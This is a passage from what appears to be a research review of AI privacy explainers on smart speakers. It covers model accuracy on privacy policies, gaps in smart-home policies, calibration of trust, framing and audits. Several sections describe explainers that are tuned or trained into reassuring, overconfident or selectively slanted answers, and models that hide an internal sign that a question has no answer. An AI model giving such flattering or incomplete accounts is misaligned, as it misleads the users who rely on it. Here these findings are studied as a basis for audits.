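Most research findings about layout do not apply to spoken notices, because headings, tables, icons and highlighting work by helping readers find the right place on a page. The designer of a spoken notice can choose what comes first, how long the notice lasts and when it pauses for a question. Brevity therefore matters even more than on a screen, and so does the risk that people will mistake a short summary for the full notice.

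A spoken notice has the advantage of reaching people whose hands are full, people who cannot see a screen, and everyone else in the room. But everyone in the room also hears the user's questions. One of Nexa's users said she would hesitate to discuss sensitive information aloud, and another, who shared her speaker with her family, sometimes wanted to search or shop without them knowing. People with more to ask about may therefore be less willing to ask where others can hear.

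A speaker could send a written copy of each answer to the owner's phone, which would let people reread it and check their settings. But many would probably not open the message, so the spoken answer would still need to make sense on its own.

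## Whether the assistant's answers are correct

Someone listening to a smart speaker has no text to check an answer against, so a false answer may do more harm than no answer. Suppose the owner of a connected thermostat asks an AI explainer, "Can the company tell when I'm out?" The thermostat sends its readings to the company every few minutes, so the true answer is yes. The explainer might still answer "no" because of:

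- Misreading: the policy does mention the readings, but in a section about improving the service, which the explainer overlooks.
- Omission: the policy covers only the company's website and customer accounts, and the explainer treats the lack of any mention as a "no".
- Misdescription: the company states in its policy that it collects no data, and the explainer repeats this accurately.

A better language model would misread the policy less often and could point out an omission instead of guessing. But if the policy were its only source, it could not correct anything the policy described wrongly.

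### How well models read policies

In *Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability*, Mori, Ito and colleagues (2025) gave language models and people the same quiz. They wrote a short Japanese privacy policy for a fictitious step-counting app, then made four worse versions. One had double negatives, long sentences and an illogical order. The other three had faults more typical of privacy policies, such as vague terms, scattered details and missing information.

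GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models of mid-2024, each answered seven multiple-choice questions about every version ten times. The researchers also collected valid answers from 449 people, who each read one version.

| Main fault in the policy | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Poor writing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
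| Technical and vague terms | 69% | 43% | 57% | 51% |
| Scattered details | 86% | 70% | 86% | 59% |
| Missing information | 71% | 59% | 57% | 59% |

In Mori and colleagues' study, the three models averaged about 80% and people averaged 63.0%. The paper gives the models' average as 85.2%, but that is the average for GPT-4o alone. When information was missing, people did about as well as Gemini and Claude.

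Neither poor writing nor jargon affected the models' answers. Every model correctly answered the question about what "ISO 27001 certification" meant for the company's security measures, while only 44% of people did. This supports the case for building explainers, since jargon is one of the main reasons people give up on privacy policies.

Questions were harder when the relevant details were in different sections. One question required combining the section on data collection with a later one on sharing data within the corporate group. GPT-4o and Gemini used only the data collection section and got the answer wrong every time, while Claude used both. Only 15% of people answered correctly.

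The low scores for vague terms are partly due to how Mori and colleagues marked the answers. The policy mentioned using data "to provide the basic functions of the service", and they expected readers to infer that this included counting steps. They marked the models wrong for answering that the policy did not make this clear, though many people would consider that answer sensible. If GPT-4o's two answers of this kind counted as correct, its score on that version would rise from 69% to 97%.

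The models nearly always gave the same answer in all ten attempts, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had set them to vary as little as possible, so everyday chatbots may be less consistent. Still, an owner who asks again and gets the same answer has not confirmed that it is correct.

Real policies were harder. Mori and colleagues gave GPT-4o the policies of 19 popular Android apps, asked which types of data each company used for which purposes, and checked its answers against the labels that developers fill in for Google's app store. For every policy, GPT-4o missed at least a quarter of the practices listed on the label, and for five it missed all of them. It reported unlisted practices much less often than it missed listed ones.

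These results combine cases where the policy was misread with cases where it left the information out. Some policies described data only as "customer's personal information", or sent readers to another page for the details, so no reader could have found the answers in the text. In others, the information was in a table that became jumbled when the researchers converted it to plain text. An explainer that fetches policies from the web could jumble tables in the same way without anyone noticing.

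### When the policy has no answer

In the version with missing information, the company listed the data it collected in one section and its purposes in another, without connecting them. Readers could not tell, for example, whether it used email addresses for advertising, so the correct answer was that the policy did not include this information. GPT-4o and Claude answered as if the company used all the data for all the purposes. On the two questions affected by this gap, the three models gave one correct answer in 60 attempts. People did little better, with 6.5% answering one question correctly and 21.5% the other.

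Errors of this kind matter most for an explainer because owners are unlikely to catch them. Owners who follow a link to the source will find real sentences that seem to support the answer, and most people would draw the same wrong conclusion from them. The error also keeps owners from learning that a company has not disclosed something, such as how it uses location data. If they knew, they could ask the company, complain or buy a different product, but a definite answer gives them no reason to.

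*An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Models were particularly good at identifying passages that did not contain the requested information. On most tasks, the best models had an F1 score of about 0.9 or higher. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's findings that are correct, with recall, the share of the relevant information that it finds. The researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to invent data practices.

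But they tested one passage at a time, while an explainer has to determine whether a whole policy contains an answer. Several passages may each nearly answer the question, as the two lists in the step-counter's policy did. An explainer can also be too cautious, as PRISMe was after Freiberger and colleagues made it stricter about unsupported answers.

Models that reason at length before answering can still have this problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, found that reasoning models did badly on questions without an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that such models had detected that a problem was unsolvable, even when their answers did not mention it. Both were general tests rather than tests of privacy questions, and they used models from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results suggest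 that developers should test for this weakness rather than assume that a more capable model will not have it.

### Tests of newer models

*GenAIPABench* (Hamid, Samidi and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, put 32 questions about the privacy policies of Uber, Spotify, Airbnb, Facebook and Twitter to ChatGPT-4, Bard and Bing AI. The questions came from company FAQs, online forums and an earlier study of ordinary users. In 58 of the 160 combinations of question and company (36%), the policy did not explicitly answer the question. The number of unanswered questions ranged from 8 each for Uber and Spotify to 15 for Facebook.

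ChatGPT-4 and Bing AI often had median scores at or near the maximum, but their scores for individual answers varied widely. Bard did worse, especially at citing the right part of the policy. None of the three did clearly worse on the policies that left more questions unanswered. This seems to conflict with the results of Mori and colleagues, but it may be easier to detect that a policy never mentions a subject than that two related statements together don't quite answer the question.

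The scores also say less about accuracy than they seem to. Hamid and colleagues rated each answer from −1 to +1 for relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness and citation, then converted the total T to a ten-point scale:

score = (T + 5) ÷ 10 × 9 + 1.

An answer that was relevant and clear but wrong, incomplete and badly cited would total −1 and still score 4.6 out of 10. A clear but wrong answer may be worse than a confusing one for someone deciding whether to put a camera in a bedroom.

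*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT. The models first checked whether each policy contained the information that the GDPR requires. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 94%, compared with 48% for an older specialised tool.

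The models did well partly because they inferred what a company implied but did not state. For instance, one company wrote that it verified people's identity before giving them access to their data. The models correctly inferred that people had a right of access, which the older tool missed. The same kind of inference also led the earlier models to connect data with purposes when the company had not.

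Finding contradictions was much harder. Given a short instruction, GPT-5.2 flagged 44, but only 4 were real. Given a detailed definition, it flagged 19, of which 5 were real. Many of the false alarms were superficial differences, such as a policy giving different company names for customers in different regions.

Some of the real contradictions would matter to an ordinary user. TikTok stated in one place that it did not share personal information for one kind of targeted advertising, and in another that it shared information with business partners for purposes including advertising. Someone who asked an explainer about advertising could get either answer, depending on which passage it found. Aryal and colleagues found 18 real contradictions across all the models and instructions they tried, but 15 of these turned up with only one combination of model and instruction.

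The models also labelled passages in a separate set of website policies that human experts had already labelled. The models found about 71% of the data collection and sharing practices that the experts had found. When the models identified a sharing practice, their label matched the experts' 91% of the time. An explainer with these results would be right about most of the sharing it mentioned but would omit nearly three in ten collection and sharing practices. The experts sometimes disagreed with one another, so some of the missing 29% may be debatable.

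These tasks are closer to a regulator's work than to the questions a smart-speaker owner would ask, and newer models have since surpassed both of those tested. No published study appears to have measured how accurately the leading models of late 2026 answer owners' questions about home devices. The results so far suggest that such a study should focus on details that are missing, scattered or contradictory, because models have read clear policies almost perfectly since 2024.

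### What Alexa answers

An assistant already in people's homes may do much worse than the best model available. In *Expert-Generated Privacy Q&A Dataset for Conversational AI and User Study Insights*, Leschanowsky, Salamatjoo and colleagues (2025) asked Amazon's Alexa 42 privacy questions in January 2023, and it answered four correctly. They asked again in January 2025 and found no drastic change.

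The researchers collected questions by asking 11 people to imagine that a voice assistant had revealed surprising knowledge of their mother's address and taste in flowers. They added questions from existing collections, then chose a varied set. They removed questions whose answers were not in Amazon's documents, so gaps in the policy cannot explain Alexa's poor results. They also asked each question several times and checked that Alexa had heard it correctly.

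| Alexa's response | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| An excuse, such as "Sorry, I don't know that" | 12 |
| Facts about the account, calendar or device instead of an answer | 12 |
| A statement from another website | 5 |
| No response | 5 |
| A referral to the help section | 4 |
| A privacy control, such as deleting recent recordings | 3 |
| An explanation of how Amazon uses the data | 1 |

After an excuse, people at least know they have not had an answer, but some of the other responses could mislead them. In one case, Alexa cited a website called Redflash.com for the claim that Amazon does not give customers' email addresses or phone numbers to third-party sellers. A listener might easily have taken this for an official statement. In another, Alexa answered a privacy question by saying there was nothing on the calendar for the next 30 days.

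Alexa did best on questions about voice recordings. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that public outcry about the recordings may be the reason. Amazon had already introduced commands such as "Alexa, delete everything I said today", which customers had used "millions of times", according to Amazon's *Alexa makes privacy even easier*.

The researchers also drafted new answers from Amazon's documents and had a privacy technologist, three conversation designers and a data-protection lawyer revise the drafts. Four people then compared a sample of the new answers with Alexa's own, covering five questions. They rated one set of the new answers best for quality in 53% of its comparisons, and Alexa's answers worst in 73% of theirs.

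Four people are too few to show what users in general would prefer, and all four had expertise in linguistics. They also judged the answers without taking a comprehension test. The study is more useful as an example of how a company could prepare checked answers to common questions. Leschanowsky and colleagues had tried extracting the relevant passages from Amazon's documents with GPT-4, but gave up because it produced false excerpts and relied on general knowledge instead of the text.

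Many owners now have a different assistant, Alexa+. It is free to all members of Amazon's Prime subscription service, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). According to Amazon's *Change Your Alexa Privacy Settings*, customers can ask an Echo "What are my privacy settings?" or tell it to update them. An assistant that handles these settings commands well could still fail to explain who listens to recordings.

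No published test appears to have measured how accurately Alexa+ answers privacy questions. Researchers could start by asking Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home the 42 questions that Leschanowsky and colleagues have made public. They should add questions that the companies' documents do not answer, because the original set cannot show whether an assistant responds that it has no answer. An assistant based on a language model will probably give fewer non-answers than the old Alexa, but may give more false answers that sound plausible.

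### What smart-home policies leave out

Even an assistant that reads privacy policies perfectly needs one that covers the device. In *Smart Home Privacy Policies Demystified*, Manandhar, Kafle and colleagues (2022) searched for the policies of 596 companies whose products work with popular smart-home platforms such as Alexa and Apple HomeKit. After checking company websites, search results, the app store and finally the companies' own apps, they found no policy at all for 63 companies, some of which sold security cameras or baby monitors. Another 225 had policies that covered only things like their websites, apps and customer accounts.

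The researchers then checked how specifically the remaining policies described the data from each device. The table combines their results.

| Companies with... | Number | Share of 596 |
|---|---|---|
| a policy that covers their devices | 292 | 49% |
| a policy that also describes specific device data | 200 | 34% |
| a policy that does so for every type of device they sell | 150 | 25% |

The true shares may be slightly higher, because 16 companies had policies only in other languages and the researchers could not copy the text of another eight. But the researchers accepted a general mention of "audio/video" data for a camera, so even the 150 most complete policies might omit how long the company keeps a recording.

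Owlet's privacy policy, for example, described the heart-rate data from its smart sock for babies but not the sound and video from its baby monitor. An assistant asked what the monitor collects should reply that the policy doesn't cover it, but one that searches for the closest passage might describe the sock's data instead. Electrolux wrote only that it would collect "information about your use of the Smart Appliance and the App", which could cover almost any data.

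Policies were even less specific about sharing. Of the 284 device policies that Manandhar and colleagues could analyse, 186 discussed sharing "personal data" without making clear whether this included data from the device. Only 24 explicitly described sharing device data and named at least one company that received it. For the other 260, even a good assistant could not have told an owner from the policy which companies received the device's data.

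Finding the right policy was difficult too. Honeywell's website and a search engine led the researchers to two policies that did not cover devices. The links in the app store were broken, and one of Honeywell's apps required them to register before showing a policy. They eventually found the device policy in another app. For 42 companies, the policy was available only inside an app, where a third-party explainer that searches the web might not find it. The explainer could then answer confidently from a website policy that does not cover the device.

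The study counted every company equally, so it does not show how many owners these gaps affect. The largest brands may have better policies, though Panasonic had none that covered its devices. Some companies have probably improved their policies since the study, as nine sent the researchers updated versions and six were working on changes. The researchers also contacted 43 companies that had no policy, and none replied.

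Policies also contain little information for bystanders, the people a device records who neither bought it nor set it up. Researchers who reviewed the policies of leading brands in the United States and the EU found that most left bystanders' privacy to the owner, according to Help Net Security's *Connected homes*. More recently, *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) examined 49 apps and found that none explicitly mentioned visitors or offered features for them, according to Help Net Security's *Apple privacy labels often don't match what Chinese smart home apps do*. If a babysitter asks a speaker "What happens to recordings of me?", the policy was probably not written with that question in mind.

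### Policies that misdescribe the device

Companies can also publish wrong information. Eight of the companies Manandhar and colleagues studied stated that they collected no information, including Nuheat, which sells thermostats and floor heating. Yet Nuheat had a mobile app and advertised that its products worked with Alexa and Google Assistant, which suggests that they sent data over the internet. The company may have passed the data on without storing it and not considered this collection. But California's privacy law defines collection broadly, and an owner who hears that the company "collects nothing" would probably not expect the thermostat to send out any data.

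Mistakes in a policy can also make a device sound more intrusive than it is. GeoSmartPro sold only smart fans, but its policy mentioned collecting customers' weight, body fat, and camera images. Manandhar and colleagues found irrelevant data in 29 policies and suspected that some companies had copied a template without editing it. An assistant that read GeoSmartPro's policy correctly would still give customers a false warning that their fan might collect this data.

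These examples come from comparing policies with the products a company sells. Recording what the devices actually send would be better evidence, but Manandhar and colleagues considered this too expensive for thousands of products. Researchers can identify the servers that many devices contact, but finding out what data the devices send is much harder, even for a handful of them. Someone also has to use every feature, since a camera, for example, may send different data when it detects a face.

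Smaller studies have found mismatches between privacy policies and practice. Ahmad and colleagues (2022), who measured how well apps for connected devices met privacy requirements, cite five earlier studies that found policies incomplete or inconsistent with what companies did. Help Net Security reports that the study of 49 Chinese apps often found differences between the policies and what researchers saw in the apps, covering data collection, sharing, users' controls and security. Apple's privacy labels also often failed to match the apps, so an explainer could not reliably use them to correct a policy.

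Comparing a policy with an app's screens can show that a promised setting is missing, but not what data leaves the home. Even a recording of the device's traffic, which can show which companies receive data, can't show what they do with it afterward. If a company promised to delete transcripts after 30 days but kept them for a year, outsiders could find out only by getting access to the company's servers or from a regulator or whistleblower. Published mismatches therefore probably understate how often policies are wrong about retention and use, and many of the questions owners might ask are about those subjects.

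### Why a comprehension test can miss a false answer

Suppose the explainer wrongly tells the thermostat's owner that the company cannot tell when the owner is out, and the owner believes it. A later quiz asks, "Can the company tell when you are out?" and the owner answers "no". Whether that answer is marked correct depends on why the explainer was wrong.

| Reason for the explainer's "no" | Correct answer according to the policy | What is true | Mark for "no" |
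|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Omission | The policy does not say | Yes | Wrong |
| Misdescription | No | Yes | Right |

A quiz marked against the policy would reveal the misreading, and it would reveal the omission if "the policy does not say" was one of the options. But it would mark answers that repeated the policy's misdescription as correct, and the better the explainer conveyed the policy, the more people would believe something false.

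The effect on scores can be large. Suppose a quiz has ten true/false questions and the policy is wrong about two of them. People who guess will get five right on average. After talking to an explainer that conveys the policy perfectly, they give the policy's answer to all ten. Their score rises from 50% to 100% if the quiz is marked against the policy, but only to 80% if it is marked against what the device does. On the two questions the policy gets wrong, marking against the policy shows a rise from 50% to 100%, although people's accuracy about the device has fallen from 50% to zero.

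This problem does not affect experiments with fictitious products, such as the German fitness app, because whatever the researchers write about an invented app is true. It could affect experiments with real policies, such as the OpenAI and TikTok policies that Méndez and Such used. Those experiments still measure how well people understand a policy, but that shows how well they understand the company's data practices only if the policy is accurate.

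Researchers testing an explainer for a real smart speaker could prepare two answer keys, one based on the policy and the other on the best available evidence about the device, such as its recorded traffic. Where the keys differed, they could see whether the explainer had misled people. If there was no independent evidence, as with most promises about deletion, they could score only whether people knew what the company had promised.

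Explainers could make the same distinction. If the company breaks its promise, "Your transcripts are deleted after 30 days" is false, but "The company states that it deletes transcripts after 30 days" is still accurate. An explainer can also use better sources than the policy. The program that Yan and colleagues built to write notices for Alexa skills reads each skill's code, so it can detect a request for a phone number even if the developer left that request out of the policy.

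## Whether people trust the assistant as much as it deserves

Trust in an AI explainer is well calibrated if it rises and falls with the explainer's accuracy. Suppose a smart speaker answers 80 of an owner's 100 privacy questions correctly. An owner who is 80% sure of each answer trusts the speaker about the right amount overall. One who is 95% sure trusts it too much, and one who is 50% sure will disregard many correct answers.

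To measure calibration, researchers group the answers by how confident people were in them, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose the owner is 95% confident in 60 of 100 answers, of which 90% are correct, and 85% confident in the other 40, of which 65% are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

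If an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, an owner who is 80% sure of each answer has no calibration error but cannot tell which 20 are wrong. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Researchers measure it as the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

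Readers seldom think they have understood legal text, because they notice when they get lost. They get no such warning when they read a fluent answer. Sun and colleagues' participants reported far more trust and confidence after using the explainer than after reading the policy. In the British phone contract trial, the summary table made people feel better informed, although overall they were not.

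A privacy policy can also give false confidence to people who haven't read it. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015) cites a survey in which 62% of respondents wrongly believed that if a website had a privacy policy, it could not share their information without permission. An assistant that explains the policy could correct that belief or create other false ones.

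### How far people overestimate AI answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed each of 301 people in the United States 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two older models, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025).

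The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants did not see. This probability separated correct from wrong answers fairly well, with discrimination scores of 75% to 78%. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. On the exam questions, they also considerably overestimated the models' accuracy.

The size of that overestimate is weak evidence about current explainers. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions were so hard for the models. It is more worrying that participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that does not depend on how many answers were wrong. Like most owners who ask about data practices, most participants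 lacked the knowledge to check the answers.

In another part of the study, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An assistant that pads its answers could therefore gain more trust than it deserves. Spoken answers may reduce this risk somewhat because they have to be short.

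A model's confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions on their own and then with a model's help. Self-reported confidence rose most clearly among those who saw both the model's answers and its stated confidence. They also seemed to answer faster in later rounds, which may mean they gave each answer less thought.

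### Whether the knowledge is as deep as it seems

People can believe a correct answer and still overestimate what they have learned from it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 people learned about a topic from either a language model's summaries or an ordinary web search. Those who used the model developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who search the web have to find and combine sources themselves, whereas people who read a summary don't.

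In one experiment, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 evaluators rated it without knowing its source. They found advice based on a model's answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). This could matter in a shared home, where one person may ask the smart speaker questions and pass its answers on to everyone else.

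But an explainer for a thermostat usually replaces a policy that the owner was never going to open, rather than an evening of web searches, and shallow knowledge is better than none. The participants also had little reason to dig deeper. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

Research in education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy*, an article on how to use language models well, describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that associated using them with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. It argues that much depends on how teachers use them. Someone asking a smart speaker about transcripts has no teacher to set exercises or correct mistakes, so the gains may not carry over.

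A trial of explainers could measure both problems with little extra work by asking people how sure they are of each quiz answer. If the explainer's users scored ten points higher than the label's users but were thirty points more confident, they would know more but also be more likely to act on a mistake.

### A policy, a label or a chatbot

Konopka, Thatcher and Wiesche (2026), in *Beyond The Wall Of Text*, compared three kinds of notice that a smart-home owner might get, using a financial service's privacy policy. They randomly assigned 240 people to see the policy alone, with a privacy label, or with a chatbot that answered privacy questions. The label and the chatbot both raised trust, but only the chatbot also reduced concern about privacy.

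Konopka and colleagues explain the results with justice theory, a theory of why people feel fairly treated. The label raised trust through procedural justice, the sense that the company follows a fair process. The chatbot raised it through interactional justice, the sense that the company treats people considerately and explains itself.

The abstract reports measures of trust, perceived fairness and privacy concern, but not comprehension. If the researchers did not measure comprehension, the result has two opposite explanations. People may have asked the chatbot about the practices that worried them, learned that they were harmless, and relaxed. Or they may have relaxed because the chatbot answered politely, without learning much about the practices. In that case, the chatbot would have removed the worry that might have led them to look more closely.

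The second account becomes more plausible if people trust the assistant because it treats them considerately, since feeling well treated doesn't tell them what happens to their data. But this doesn't settle the matter, because giving a clear and honest answer is also considerate.

The difference between the label and the chatbot is also uncertain. With three equal groups of 80, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more (√(16/80)). The label may have reduced concern by an amount too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

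A better test would vary the company's data practices as well as the format. In the German fitness-app experiment, people who saw a notice of intrusive practices on a separate screen became less willing to use the app, which is how informed people should react. If a chatbot informs people, it should raise their trust in companies with mild practices and lower it in companies with intrusive ones. If trust rises in both cases, the chatbot is only reassuring people.

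### When the device maker runs the explainer

A device maker has a commercial reason to prefer reassurance, because ordinary privacy notices can put customers off. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) describes research by Brough, Norton, Sciarappa and John, who found that formal notices could reduce trust and willingness to buy, even when they emphasised how well the company protected data. The researchers compared this to visiting a house with bulletproof windows and starting to wonder whether the neighbourhood is safe. In a field experiment, displaying the protections prominently drove customers away.

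If formal notices put customers off and chatbots make them trust the company more, the device maker can benefit, without lying to anyone, by keeping the policy in a menu and having the chatbot greet people at setup.

An explainer can mislead people even if no one at the company intends it to. Suppose a team tests two versions and keeps the one that leads more people to finish setup. One version discloses upfront that staff review some recordings, while the other discloses this only when asked. The team will probably keep the second version, and after twenty such tests the explainer could be very reassuring and still entirely accurate. Training can have a similar effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if people prefer confident answers, training a model on their ratings may teach it to express more confidence.

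Acquisti and colleagues argue that companies that depend on people's data understand what triggers privacy concerns much better than the people themselves do. Even a real improvement in privacy controls can serve a company's interests. In one experiment they review, people who got more explicit control over which of their answers researchers could publish shared more sensitive information with a wider audience. An explainer that offers to change settings also gives people a sense of control, so they may confide more in the smart speaker.

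The maker's explainer still has an advantage besides its access to the customer's account, which is that the maker cannot easily blame anyone else for a false answer. The conflict of interest is therefore most likely to affect what the explainer emphasises, leaves out or asks next, and a check for false statements would miss those effects.

### How two accurate answers lead to different choices

People's privacy choices depend heavily on how the options are presented. In a field experiment that Acquisti and colleagues describe, shoppers received either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name, and could then swap it for the other. Both groups had the same choice, but 52.1% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the traceable card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

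Similar effects can weaken a truthful notice. In *Uninformed Consent*, a thesis on privacy decisions, Adjerid (2018) found that people sometimes disclosed less after a simple notice of weak protection, but that small changes could manipulate or cancel this effect. In one experiment, people reacted to whether the protection seemed better or worse by comparison, although the actual risk was the same. In another, simple distractions between the notice and the request for information removed the notice's effect. A short delay was enough, which explains the title of *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013), an article on the limits of transparency and control. If a short delay can do this, an explanation at setup may have little influence on what someone tells a speaker a month later.

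Presentation can also help people act on their concerns. Acquisti and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which most people ignored the sellers' privacy policies and bought from the cheapest. When a search engine showed how well each seller protected privacy, most paid about 5% more to buy from a more protective seller.

The clearest evidence about conversation comes from *Privacy Strategies for Conversational AI and their Influence on Users' Perceptions and Decision-Making* (Leschanowsky, Popp and Peters, 2023). Participants used a text chatbot to check a credit card balance or order a pizza. The chatbot asked for access to their card details or location, though it could not obtain either. It then asked each of the 373 people who agreed one of four questions about what should happen to the data. The table combines the two tasks, using the study's published percentages and statistical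 model.

| The chatbot's question | Share who chose deletion |
|---|---|
| "I will save your data for future interactions now, okay?" | About 11% |
| The same question, with 20 seconds to think about it | About 8% |
| A choice between deleting the data and saving it | About 36% |
| "Do you want me to delete your data from this interaction now?" | About 70% |

The researchers report that the one-sentence offer to delete multiplied the odds of deletion by 21.2. Odds are the ratio of people who chose deletion to people who did not, so reading this figure as a change in the share who chose deletion would exaggerate the effect. That share rose more than sixfold, which is still a very large effect.

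Most people seem to have agreed to whatever the chatbot proposed. About 89% accepted its plan to save the data, and about 70% accepted its offer to delete it. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have been similar. If they were, at least 59% of people (89 + 70 − 100) would have said yes to either question, and whoever wrote the question decided what happened to their data.

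The wording did not significantly change how people rated their privacy, so people the chatbot had steered toward saving their data apparently felt no less protected. People's general privacy concerns did not predict their choices. The 20-second pause, which the researchers had included to encourage reflection, had no significant effect, perhaps because it gave people no new information to consider.

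Answers to questions can steer people in the same way. Suppose an Amazon customer who has chosen not to save recordings asks whether the company keeps what they say about a rash. An explainer could accurately reply either that Amazon does not save the recordings or that it keeps a written transcript for 30 days. A customer who heard the first answer would probably keep asking the speaker about their health, while one who heard the second might look up the rash somewhere else. Both would correctly answer a quiz question about whether Amazon saves the audio.

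Even with the missing fact added, the assistant's wording can make a practice sound safer or riskier. "We delete the transcript after just 30 days" and "We keep a transcript of everything you said for a month" describe the same retention period, but the first sounds like a protection and the second like a warning. Ebert, Fischer-Hübner and Human (2026), in *From procedures to peril*, favour telling users about risks instead of procedures. That would make answers more useful but also give the writer more discretion, because nobody knows exactly how likely most privacy harms are.

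People may still have real preferences despite these findings. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) attributes seemingly inconsistent privacy choices to uncertainty about the risks rather than flawed reasoning. Acquisti and colleagues likewise think that people unsure of the consequences look for cues in the situation. If so, better information should make wording matter less. Researchers could test this by explaining the data practices to half of the participants before asking the chatbot's questions. If the gap between 11% and 70% were smaller for that half, the explanation would have given them some protection against being steered.

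### Citing the policy

The usual remedy for misplaced trust is to link each statement to the passage that supports it. Several PRISMe users asked for such links, but people who ask for links may not open them.

No published study appears to have counted how often users of a privacy explainer open its sources, so there is little direct evidence on whether people check its claims. The nearest evidence, from web searches, is mixed. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click to another website. It also reports that people who took up language models visited more websites, so AI answers do not simply stop people from reading elsewhere. Neither finding shows whether someone opened a page to check a particular claim.

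*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, an eye-tracking study, examined how students check information by comparing those who used web search, an AI tool or both. It argues that the convenience of AI answers may reduce browsing, comparison and verification, and that using a search engine afterwards lets students confirm the facts.

Links may not deepen understanding much either. People who used a version of ChatGPT that supplied material from the web still learned less than people who searched the web themselves, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Most people in the earlier experiments also did not open privacy links when doing so was optional.

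Even a few careful readers could help others by reporting the errors they find, though people using a speaker have no citation to click. A citation also can't show what an answer leaves out, and it may make the answer look well supported to people who never open it.

### Stating uncertainty

An explainer could instead tell people how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure".

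The researchers then simulated an honest model by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's confidence tracked accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Knowing that the model was unsure did not tell them the right answer. A camera owner who knows the assistant is unsure can ask the company or keep the camera out of the bedroom, so the warning could be more useful at home.

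The warning is only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models' stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, and that the gap widened on harder questions. Privacy explainers may therefore be most overconfident when details are missing, scattered or contradictory, which is when an owner most needs a warning.

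The method a developer uses to estimate confidence also matters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The difference was largest, at 26.8% on average, when models expressed their confidence in words, and smallest when researchers used the probability the model assigned to the answer being true. A developer would probably do better to base the wording about confidence on such probabilities than to let the explainer describe its own certainty.

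Even then, the stated confidence would cover only what the policy promises, not whether the company keeps its promises.

### Independent explainers and audits

An assistant run by a consumer group would avoid the maker's conflict of interest, but it might have the opposite bias. A group that campaigns on privacy may describe every practice as alarming, and people who avoid a harmless device as a result are also trusting the assistant more than it deserves.

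A general chatbot is independent of the company that makes the smart speaker, but its provider also has a commercial interest in people's data. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) examines how five chatbot providers reuse their customers' conversations.

People may not recognise which explainer is independent, or may not care. *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* reports surveys of 486 people about chatbots that work with outside services. Participants sometimes trusted the outside services more to personalise answers, but felt more in control within the chatbot company's own system when it shared data externally. If device owners feel in control using the maker's explainer, they may prefer it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

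Audits could address the conflict directly. An auditor would ask the explainer the same questions many times, in different words, and check the answers against the policy and the best evidence about the device. That would catch false statements. To look for slanted ones, the auditor could, for example, give the explainer the maker's policy with a competitor's name on it. If the explainer mentions the human reviewers unprompted when describing the competitor but omits them when describing its own maker, the difference is evidence of bias, even if every sentence is true.

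The auditor could then show the answers to ordinary people and measure how their trust changes. Trust should fall after an explanation of practices that most people object to. A company can quickly change its explainer after launch, so the auditor would need to repeat the tests after each update, ideally through ordinary customer accounts that the company cannot recognise as the auditor's.

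## Whether understanding gives residents and visitors a real choice

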